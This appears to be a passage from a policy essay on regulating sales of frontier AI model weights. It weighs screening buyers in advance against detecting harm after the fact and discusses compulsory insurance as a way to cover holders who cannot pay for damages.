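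Another argument is that nobody can predict harms well enough for screening to work. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) says that some AI behaviour appears only after people start using a system, so even elaborate advance checks can't anticipate every harm. It also argues that scholars have neglected what to do after harm has happened. The point about prediction is convincing for a model's behaviour, but judging a buyer is often simpler. Officials don't have to foresee every use of Marlow's model to refuse a copy to a company that has already passed technology to a hostile army.

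Detection also produces information that screening doesn't. If an agency audited a random sample of approved buyers each year, it could estimate how many harmful ones it was letting through and see which warning signs it had overlooked. It couldn't measure *q*, *s* or *f* from these audits alone, because all three also depend on how many refused buyers were harmful.

Later detection is worth paying for even after screening. In the example with $10 billion of harm per transfer, screening misses 4 of the 20 harmful buyers. Detection that removed just 10% of the harm they do would save $4 billion, or $4 million for each of the 1,000 applicants, which could easily cover its cost. Without screening, the same detection would save $20 billion, so a good screen makes detection less valuable.

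A government that relied mainly on later penalties could require every holder of frontier weights to carry insurance, which might solve the problem of companies that can't pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that the insurance has to be compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure against a debt it could never pay anyway. An insurer with its own money at stake would inspect Marlow's security and charge more if it was bad, which might work better than an official inspection. But this would still be a check before the transfer, since a buyer who couldn't get insurance couldn't have the weights. Insurers also generally refuse to cover harm that a customer causes on purpose, so the requirement would do more to prevent carelessness than to stop spies.
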